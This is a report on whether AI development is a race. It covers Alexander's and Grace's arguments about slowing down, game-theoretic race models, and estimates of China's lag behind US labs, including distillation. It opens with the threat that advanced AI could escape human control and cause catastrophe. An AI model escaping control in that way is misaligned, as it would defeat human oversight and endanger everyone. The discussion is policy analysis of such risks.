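# Whether AI races can be avoided by getting other actors to slow down, and who should do the work

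## The question and the terms it uses

Slowing down AI development is one of several proposed responses to the danger that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control and cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. The main alternative is technical research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Researchers hope to solve this problem before anyone builds a system powerful enough for a failure to be fatal. A slowdown would give that research, and the laws and institutions around it, more time. The usual objection is that AI development is a race, meaning that each developer or country goes faster because it expects the others to continue. According to this objection, whoever slows down only hands the lead to someone less careful.

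### Alexander's argument against slowing down

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered a question his readers kept asking about the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, funders and advocates who work on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. Many in that community believe AI could end the world, and readers wondered why they don't treat AI companies the way environmental activists treat oil companies. Alexander replied that the two camps were hardly separate. People worried about AI had helped to found DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI and Anthropic, and two of the biggest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI. He compared the situation to Exxon and Greenpeace belonging to one "fossil fuel community" and going to the same parties.

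Alexander thought a campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those most easily shamed, which in 2022 he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders relented or their staff quit, he argued, the lead would pass to firms just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether people would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at most tasks, in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that if the real ones were 2030 and 2060, the thirty extra years might transform alignment research so thoroughly that even sceptics would pay attention. That is a large concession, because it makes his conclusion depend on how much time a slowdown gains and how much worse the next developer is, and he estimates neither.

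Regulation would avoid part of this problem, since laws also bind people without scruples. Alexander was more open to it than his conclusion suggests. He imagined a coalition of organised labour, civil libertarians, campaigners for algorithmic fairness and conservatives hostile to technology. He also imagined rules that the biggest companies would welcome because they would crush smaller competitors. But American law does not bind China, whose government calls leadership in AI a cornerstone of national security, so he added a third date, China in 2048, to his choice. He wrote that an agreement with China "sounds really hard". When he said so to AI policy specialists, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

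His last argument was that the AI safety community depended on goodwill. The companies paid for safety teams, gave them the latest models to study and listened to proposals for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Safety work also needed to recruit students and academics, most of whom liked AI research. If the safety community tried to stop that research, these people might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Alexander described the choice as keeping an alliance or betraying it, and found the case for betrayal "pretty slim".

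### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, answered him and a number of other sceptics in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She wrote that she could go either way on whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term was a good idea, though her tentative guess was yes. She was sure, however, that people had dismissed a whole range of possible actions without thinking much about them. They had spent a decade and a half on a technical problem that might be too hard for anyone to solve, then declined to try coordination because it would involve so many people. While this does not show that a slowdown is feasible, it shows that difficulty alone cannot rule one out when the alternative may be just as difficult. Alexander had conceded as much to the policy specialists.

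She also disputed each of his arguments. She doubted that the situation is a race in the strict sense, because a sensible player acts differently when the prize may kill the winner. She rejected the word "betrayal" because, she argued, AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world. If a campaign by the AI safety community would be a betrayal, she added, people outside that community could run it.

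Grace cited precedents to rebut the claim that nobody can coordinate the world. Concerns about safety or ethics have held back nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Several of these restraints took hold without a treaty in countries with quite different cultures. Such coordination can come from stigma, imitation, or simply each party seeing that something is bad for it, as in Grace's example of the whole world not eating sand.

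The precedents are good evidence that economic value does not force a technology into existence. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few of the technologies on her list seemed likely to give a decisive advantage to the first country to develop them, and the race argument rests on the assumption that AI would. Her closest case is the genetic manipulation of humans, which she thinks would make a country more competitive but which countries barely pursue. But that advantage would take a generation to arrive, so a government that expects to benefit from AI within a few years is more tempted to pursue it.

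### What counts as a slowdown

A slowdown, in the sense used from here on, is any deliberate reduction in the speed of risky AI development. Grace's definition covers three rather different things:

- Progress in AI as a whole may become slower, as it would if general funding declined.
- People and money may move from the more dangerous lines of work to safer ones, for example away from very large models. The total amount of AI research need not fall at all.
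- Developers may halt a category of work until they have strong grounds to think it safe. If some kind of system proved to be intrinsically unsafe, the halt would be permanent.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont includes both a temporary and a permanent halt. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* (2026), it would require companies to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators set safety requirements, and it would permanently ban superintelligence.

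AI companies and their staff prefer the word "pacing", meaning a managed slowdown of the most advanced models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports pacing, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. A company can also delay the release of a finished model while testing it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) doesn't count such delays as pacing, because the systems inside the company keep improving at the same rate. For the same reason, this report doesn't count them as a slowdown.

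A slowdown is unilateral if one actor makes it regardless of what others do, and conditional if an actor promises to slow down only if named others do too. Alexander's warning about handing over the lead applies to a unilateral slowdown but not to a conditional one, because under a conditional promise the actor doesn't have to slow down until its rivals have joined. However, a conditional slowdown requires the rivals to agree, which Alexander thought was really hard. It also requires verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the others are keeping to the limit.

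An actor might slow down because of persuasion, bargaining or force. Persuading it means changing what it believes, for instance by showing a company's leaders that their own product may kill them. Bargaining means offering it something in return for slowing down, without trying to change its beliefs. Grace gives an example from the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Scientists sent papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but asked the journals to delay publication. Szilárd also suggested funding for scientists who gave up the immediate credit. Forcing an actor means taking away its choice or penalizing it for not slowing down, as the Sanders bill does with prison terms for executives and the break-up of companies. All of this is slowdown work, which includes persuasion, campaigning, lawmaking,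 negotiation and building verification tools.

### The actors

Governments have the widest powers, but each can force only the companies under its jurisdiction and must persuade, bargain with or pressure the rest. The United States and China matter most because they are the two leading AI powers. In this report, "third country" means any other state.

The companies include the developers of the most advanced models and the makers of the chips that run them. Alexander's 2022 ranking, which put Salesforce among the companies chasing the leaders, is out of date. In September 2026, President Donald Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta (formerly Facebook) and the chip maker Nvidia.

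Capabilities researchers, who work at the developers and in universities, make AI systems more powerful as opposed to safer. They are not clearly separate from the AI safety community, as Alexander's history of the companies shows, and some people have moved between the two groups more than once. The public comes last in most accounts of the problem, perhaps because nobody can negotiate with it. Yet voters, customers and job-seekers can make risky work less attractive without understanding the technical details. Grace makes this point about genetic engineering, which public dislike has held back quite effectively.

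### What delay would buy, and why some doubt it

Grace started from a pessimistic case in which enormous effort delays AI by a couple of years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk, expected even less. He feared that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's lab would destroy the world about a year later.

A year's delay could still be valuable. Safety research and policy work would continue at their usual rate, and with eight billion people alive, only a small fraction of the extra time has to be used well. Relations between governments shift, so a deal that is impossible now may be possible in two years. Public opinion can change faster than that, as it did over Covid in February 2020, and such a change may lead to further delay. Grace also doubted that the delay would be so short, since regulation and general distaste often hold a technology back for much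 longer than a year or two.

One reason to doubt the case for a slowdown is that AI capabilities may jump when it ends. Suppose a law forbids companies to train larger models, while chip makers keep producing chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the law lapses, a company can use all of that at once, and its next model may be several steps beyond anything people have had the chance to study. If developers instead build whatever they can as soon as they can, progress is smoother, people are less often wrong about what the systems can do, and it is harder for one party to get far ahead. The strength of this objection depends on what the slowdown restricts. A cap on training runs alone would let hardware accumulate, which a limit on chip production, also on Grace's list of possible measures, would prevent, though methods would still improve.

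The other main doubt is whether it is too early to slow down. Safety researchers learn more from experiments on advanced systems than on primitive ones, so a month of delay is more useful to them late than early. If the most careful developer has a limited lead, it can use that lead only once and does better to save it until just before the systems become dangerous. This argument is persuasive for laboratory work, but less so for work that takes years whatever the tools, such as passing laws, negotiating with a rival power or discovering that a favoured theory is wrong. Grace thought that both doubts could go either way and knew of no analysis that settled them. In any case, the timing argument was a reason to wait in 2022, when the systems were much weaker. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI was overtaking people "in domain after domain" and that this was the period in which to slow down.

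Delay also postpones the benefits. People who might have lived to see a cure would die without it. Some have also argued that advanced AI, if it works as intended, would protect humanity from other catastrophes, so each year without it leaves humanity exposed to them. Both harms are real, but how they compare with the gain from delay depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is, and the participants have never agreed on that.

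### The position in early December 2026

By early December 2026, heads of AI companies were calling for limits on their own industry, but the calls had not yet led to American law. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the start of training for a new model by at least six weeks (The Business Times, *'Beyond our control'*, 2026). Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, but WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had not settled on the core of a bill and that Trump resisted anything that might hinder the industry. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast", and a new group called Irreplaceable had just begun a campaign, with a budget of at least a million dollars, to halt all work on the most advanced models. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi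 Jinping, agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, 2026).

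## Whether AI development is a race

In 2026, the heads of AI companies called for limits on AI while their companies kept building more powerful models. Two different situations could explain this. In the first, each company wants to build no matter what the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is what most people mean when they call AI an arms race. In the second, each company would hold back if it could count on the others to do the same, and builds only because it can't. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

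Companies could sincerely say that they would welcome a joint slowdown in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, so such statements don't show which one they are in. An agreement needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player still gains by breaking its promise to hold back. In an assurance game, a player that trusts the others to hold back has no reason to break its promise.

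### Grace's three games

Grace used three small games to show how the danger of AI changes the incentive to race. In each game, two players choose at the same time whether to build or hold back. Building always subtracts one unit from the builder's payoff.

- In the arms race, a player that builds alone takes ten units from the other. If both build, neither gains anything and each has wasted one unit.
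- In the suicide race, any building destroys everything. Both players lose ten units, and whoever built also loses the cost of building.
- In the mixed game, building by anyone causes the disaster with probability *p*. If the disaster doesn't happen, the players settle up as in the arms race.

The table gives the payoff to one player. The games are symmetric, so the other player's payoffs follow from swapping the roles.

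| This player | Other player | Arms race | Suicide race | Mixed game | Mixed game, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Builds | Holds back | +9 | −11 | 9 − 20*p* | −1 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −11 | −1 − 10*p* | −6 |

Grace worked through the mixed game for *p* = 0.5, but it is easy to solve for any value. If a player expects the other to hold back, building yields 9 − 20*p* and holding back yields 0, so building is better if *p* is below 0.45. If a player expects the other to build, holding back loses ten units, either to the disaster or to the rival. Building yields −1 − 10*p*, which is better than −10 if *p* is below 0.9.

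When *p* is below 0.45, then, building is always better, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The danger can still be large. At *p* = 0.4, both players build, each expects to lose five units, and together they run a 40% risk of destroying everything, yet neither could do better by holding back alone. When *p* is above 0.9, holding back is always better, even if the other player builds. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each player wants to match the other. This is an assurance game with two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, both build, and in the other, which both players prefer, both hold back.

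Whether they get there depends on how much they trust each other. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and a player thinks the other will build with probability *q*. The expected payoff is −6*q* − (1 − *q*), or −1 − 5*q*, for building and −10*q* for holding back. Building is therefore better if *q* is above 0.2, so a suspicion of more than 20% is enough to start a race that neither side wants. In general, the threshold is (20*p* − 9)/(10*p*). It rises to 50% at *p* = 0.6 and to 87.5% at *p* = 0.8, so players who are more afraid of the technology can hold back with less trust in each other.

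Efforts to slow AI development can therefore change what players believe about the danger, what they believe about each other, or the payoffs. A law that penalizes builders changes the payoffs. At *p* = 0.2, a penalty of six units would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a penalty of eight would make holding back the better choice in every case.

A single act can also change both kinds of belief. In the 2023 Hear This Idea interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace suggested that the United States might slow down openly. Because the country would be giving something up, observers in China could infer that Americans really believed in the danger and weren't trying to win. She contrasted this with the usual diplomatic offer, in which each side promises not to rush ahead but implies that rushing would be in its interest, and so presents the situation as a prisoner's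 dilemma. Slowing down can work as a signal only if the other side is unsure how dangerous AI is. Grace thought that giving up nuclear weapons would have conveyed much less, because everyone knew what they were for.

### What happens when the payoffs change

Grace points out that she made these payoffs up, and human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the expense of developing AI. The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. She reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. At those odds her table gives a prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who accepts both that estimate and her payoffs should conclude that AI is an arms race after all.

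A worse disaster changes this. If its harm is *D* and everything else stays the same, building is the better reply to a player who holds back only when *p* is below 9/(10 + *D*). This threshold falls from 45% to 10% when *D* = 80, and to 5% when *D* = 170. At a 10% risk, the arms race becomes an assurance game once extinction is more than eight times as bad as losing to the rival. Most people would probably say that it is. But a head of government who regards foreign domination as almost as bad as extinction would still want to build at that risk, even if the other side held back.

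The 90% threshold, by contrast, doesn't depend on how bad the disaster would be. If the other player is going to build anyway, the disaster has probability *p* whatever this player does, so its size doesn't affect the choice. A worse disaster gives two cautious players more reason to hold back together, but gives neither a reason to hold back against a player determined to build.

This result assumes that a second builder adds no danger. In a 2023 article for Time, Grace listed the danger that extra racers add among the factors that determine what kind of game AI is. Suppose the disaster is a loss of 100 units, and its probability is 50% with one builder and 55% with two. If the rival builds, holding back then yields −55 and joining in yields −56, so five extra percentage points of danger are enough to make holding back the better choice. Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice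 with riches on the far shore, where someone who sprints because a neighbour might sprint makes everyone more likely to fall in.

The payoffs also depend on the player. Grace observed that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a lot. AI development can therefore be an arms race for the companies and something close to a suicide race for the public, which bears most of the danger and gets little of the prize. This is a reason not to take the companies' word that they have no choice.

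### A small chance of winning

Friends of Grace raised an objection that is harder to answer. Suppose unaligned AI will very probably, but not certainly, kill everyone. If a rival is going to build it regardless, and the rival's control of the future would be somewhat worse than one's own, then racing may be worth it for the small chance that people survive, because so much is at stake in that case.

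The simple game supports this reasoning. A player whose rival is certain to build should also build as long as the risk *p* is below 1 − 1/*L*, where *L* is the loser's loss if the world survives. Grace's loss of ten units gives a threshold of 90%, and a loss of 100 units raises it to 99%. If the rival is certain to build and joining in adds no danger, anyone who believes that the whole future depends on who wins will want to race at almost any level of risk.

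What the simple game leaves out is that a player can do something other than build or sit still. Grace therefore made a second model, in which each player divides its effort between speed and safety. More speed raises its chance of finishing first. The winner's AI is as safe as its own safety work makes it, plus some fraction of the loser's. (She also made a version in which players choose only their speed and the amount of safety work is fixed.)

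In a worked example, Grace found that a player whose rival puts all its effort into speed should put all of its own into safety, even though it is then certain to lose the race. If it also put everything into speed, it would have an even chance of finishing first. The example gives unaligned AI only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in something mediocre for a while. It also assumes that 5% of the time the rival spoils an outcome that the player would have got right, but that half of the player's safety work reaches the rival.

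A rough calculation shows why, if we count only the chance of the best outcome and assume that getting halfway to full safety halves both of the 7% risks. If the player races and wins, that chance is 86%. If it races and loses, the chance is 95% of 86%, or about 82%, so racing gives 84% on average. If the player works only on safety, the rival wins with a 93% chance of avoiding both risks, and the player's chance of the best outcome is 95% of 93%, or about 88%. This is higher than the 86% from racing and winning, because the rival is safer.

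The same arithmetic shows that the result could easily reverse. Putting everything into safety beats putting everything into speed only if more than about 16% of the safety work reaches the rival, and Grace's friends doubted that a rival would use it. The result also requires that a rival's success be worth at least 86% as much as one's own, and people who fear that the Chinese government would impose its values on the world won't accept that. Grace claimed only that the best speed depends on many uncertain numbers and that the intuition in favour of racing is wrong in some cases, and the example does establish both points.

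### Published models of the race

Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), it showed how competitors skimp on safety to get ahead, and how knowing too much about a rival's progress can make this worse. Roussel and colleagues' own model allows for a catastrophe far worse than losing the race, which the 2016 model did not. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, took that possibility further. By Roussel and colleagues' account, it argued that a race between great powers raises the risk of both war and loss of control so much that restraint is the only sound strategy for both sides. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

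Roussel and colleagues tried to work out when each description applies. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth less, down to 0 if the winner takes everything, and both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. The result also depends on how far ahead the leader is and how uncertain the technology is.

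For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, the formulas give a race if *C* is below about 1.6 and an assurance game if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state is less sure that the extra speed from racing will gain it anything. Lower stakes also reduce the thresholds. If uncertainty stays low but the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

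When one state is ahead, the two states can also prefer opposite strategies. For example, a leader might win 88% of the time if both followed the same strategy. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, this leader prefers to pause even if the other state races, since it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The follower prefers to race even if the leader pauses, because recklessness is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and it is close to Alexander's fear about careful companies and careless ones. How much it matters in practice depends on the size of the real lead.

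These thresholds look low to anyone who thinks extinction would be many times worse than second place, partly because a state that pauses in this model can still win the race, and if it does, it wins with no risk. The "moratorium" is thus closer to slow and perfectly careful development than to a ban, which makes pausing more attractive than it would be if extra time failed to solve alignment. The evidence that governments are approaching the thresholds is thin. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. These show that people have become more worried, but not how a government weighs a catastrophe against defeat by a rival, which is what *C* measures. Two of the seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not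 gone through peer review.

The players in all these games choose once, whereas real developers watch each other and adjust. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race that unfolds over time, in which waiting lets the players learn more about a risky technology. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, is the most detailed treatment of the problem so far.

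The players are two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses a development speed between zero and one and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutions, rises at a steady speed *g*, slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. If it is above the threshold, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at a smaller rate β.

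A firm that races gains 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than it would by keeping level with the threshold. If both firms race, the extra growth in each firm's profits is (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the danger, a constant rate of disaster, is lower than this, the firms can't sustain a steady pace along the threshold and racing is an equilibrium. If one firm keeps to the safe pace while the other races, the careful firm gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. When the danger is higher than that, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between the two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Grace's three ranges reappear in this model, which has little else in common with hers, so the middle range is less likely to be merely a product of her invented numbers.

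In Grace's mixed game, a player who holds back against a builder does nothing to reduce the danger, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger depends on the most advanced system in existence, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer until the follower catches up. In one of their examples, the danger is near the upper end of the middle range. A leader that slows down, lets its rival catch up and then resumes the race earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial rate of profit, while one that races from the start earns 0.3448. The leader would still rather race, but racing earns it only about 1.5% more.

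Higher risk, faster safety research and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because if rivals learn about a firm's progress only when it releases a model, the firm can race unseen and build a lead they can't reverse. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if rivals learn about progress after a short delay, and the paper suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies to shorten it.

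If firms are already far above the safety threshold, the leader may race forever, even where pacing would have been possible from a safer starting point. Existing models remain dangerous during a pause, and safety research would take so long to catch up that the firm prefers to keep growing. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate how far above the threshold today's companies are. If they are very far above it, the model gives less support to a voluntary slowdown than its middle range suggests. However, the firms in the model count only their own lost profits as a cost of disaster. Firms that gave any weight to the harm to everyone else would be more willing to slow down.

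### How people play

All of this assumes that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race online in pairs. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but might then lose everything. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

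The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. A test of each person's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. Looking further into the data, they found that the best predictor was the opponent's previous move. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

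One would expect this kind of copying in an assurance game, and it suggests that a visible act of restraint, or a visible breach, could spread. The finding that gave the paper its title is weaker. In the fullest version of the analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the association was barely statistically significant, and the estimate was in the opposite direction for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

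The experiment did not test Grace's games directly. Reckless players could ruin only themselves, and a player who finished behind faced no danger. Both players also earned more in a round if both chose Unsafe than if both chose Safe. People who copy a rival under those rules might behave differently if the rival's recklessness could kill them. The researchers also warn against reading the associations as cause and effect.

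### Disagreement and additional players

The games so far give both players the same estimate of *p*, but real developers disagree widely about the danger. Under Grace's original payoffs, one player might put *p* at 0.6 and the other at 0.3. The worried player would prefer to hold back if the other did, but the optimist wants to build regardless. The worried player knows this and builds too, because 0.6 is below 0.9, so both race although only one wanted to.

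Making the worried player somewhat more worried would do little good. At *p* = 0.8 it would still build if the other player was certain to build, and above 0.9 it would hold back while the optimist built alone. Raising the optimist's estimate above 0.45 would help, because both could then hold back if they trusted each other. This suggests that persuasion should focus on the least worried of the serious competitors, who may also be the hardest to persuade.

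In theory, a race is harder to avoid when there are more players. At *p* = 0.5, a player can tolerate a 20% chance that its only rival will build. If it has five rivals and any one of them could cause the disaster or seize the prize, the chance that at least one builds must stay within that 20%. Assuming that they decide independently, each can have no more than about a 4% chance of building. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium. In the model that Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues present in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

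Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that very few countries have the computing power and talent to compete. This argument is reasonable for governments in 2026, but less so for companies, because several are close to the front.

Experiments have not yet helped much to settle whether AI development is a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the same race as the human participants, and then versions with three to five players. Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern varied between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game or miscalculated the payoffs, and presenting the same task differently could change their choices. Results like these are poor evidence about how companies would behave.

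### Coordination without an agreement

If the danger is high enough, nobody needs to negotiate. Grace's example of a world that doesn't eat sand is a simple case of a suicide race, in which people only need to know what sand is like to avoid eating it. She argues that if AI is bad for whoever builds it, spreading good information may be most of what is needed, apart from dealing with people who are irrational or have unusual values.

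Her other examples work even when people disagree about the danger or don't think about it. Even people who find Victorian clothes more beautiful than modern ones rarely wear them in the street, because nobody else does. As in an assurance game, they match what they expect from others. Norms about acceptable speech spread differently, because people punish those who break them and sometimes those who fail to punish. Such a norm changes the payoffs, and it can persist even if only a small group believes in the reasons for it. Governments might also pass similar laws without consulting each other, since any government has reason to fear losing power to systems it can't control.

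The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also limit their pace without a contract. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader near the safety threshold slows down, the follower catches up, and both then advance no faster than safety research does. Each firm only needs to observe the other's progress and act in its own interest.

Unlike sand, AI has been profitable to build at almost every step. A developer typically decides whether to make a model slightly better than the last one, and this usually goes well. It rarely has to choose between creating a machine that may destroy the world and creating nothing. Real developers also can't see where the safety threshold lies, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, and they are likely to disagree about which step would cross it.

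Shared caution will stop development only when everyone able to take the next step thinks that step is a bad idea, because one developer that disagrees about the danger may be enough to cause the disaster the others fear. Stigma or the law can restrain such a developer if it operates among people who share the concern. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how close it is to the leaders and whether it can keep advancing after they slow down.

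## Whether a US slowdown would hand the lead to China

Most people who argue that the United States can't afford to slow AI development have China in mind. Their argument has four premises:

- The United States would slow down.
- China would not.
- China would therefore overtake the United States.
- A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that the slowdown removed.

An American slowdown is hypothetical for now because the US government opposes one. If it happened, nobody could count on China to follow voluntarily. When the heads of American AI companies called for pacing in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Singer thought the ministry's position might change once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

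China might also slow down without choosing to. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and who slows down when the boat does. This comparison can be tested against ChinaTalk's estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind with no American work to learn from.

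### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Using these scores, it found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and it scored 145.05. OpenAI's o4-mini, released almost seven months earlier, scored 144.92. But the margin of error on Kimi's score runs from 142.80 to 146.99, and at the upper end Kimi would be slightly ahead of o3, a stronger model that OpenAI released on the same day as o4-mini.

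A gap of this kind measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that estimating how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level requires a forecast of computing power, talent and much else. The argument about a slowdown depends on that forecast, and the seven-month gap is only a starting point for it.

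Other estimates from 2026 are mostly a little lower. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of 4.4 months, based on data up to 1 September. Mozilla compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, but most leading open models are Chinese. By late autumn the gap seemed to have widened again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the lag could grow to nine. A single release on either side can move the figure by months, so these changes are weak evidence of a trend.

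Some news outlets have gone further and reported that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covered Stanford University's annual AI Index. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the numbers behind Stanford's finding. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model had 1,503 points in March and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7%. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This is a narrow margin in everyday conversation, but it doesn't measure how many months apart the two models are on the hardest tasks.

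The American lead may also be larger than public models suggest. Epoch dates each model by its release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead, though that figure is one analyst's judgement.

### What China gains by drafting

ChinaTalk borrows the word "drafting" from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. In AI, it covers everything a follower gains from a leader's work. A follower can adopt methods the leader has already shown to work, and buy training data and practice tasks a few months later at a fraction of the price. It can also learn from publications, rumours or stolen secrets.

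Learning that something is possible can help a follower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. A follower also learns what is worth building. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports, from an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis before ChatGPT led its chief executive to bet on language models.

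In distillation, the best-studied form of drafting, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and, if possible, the reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that many developers do this legitimately, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and that they can target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask. The Hindustan Times article describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation can help a weak model a great deal, but not how much it helps a model that is already near the frontier.

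Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic has accused, says Kimi K3 improved because of a new design, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

### Where the 13 months come from

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated how much distillation helps Chinese labs. By ChinaTalk's account, it found that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute used the limited evidence from distillation experiments, including DeepSeek's, to estimate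 that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese labs four times as many chips.

These figures fit a rule in which each doubling of the American advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. If China had four times as many chips, that would cancel two doublings and cut the lead by 6.5 months.

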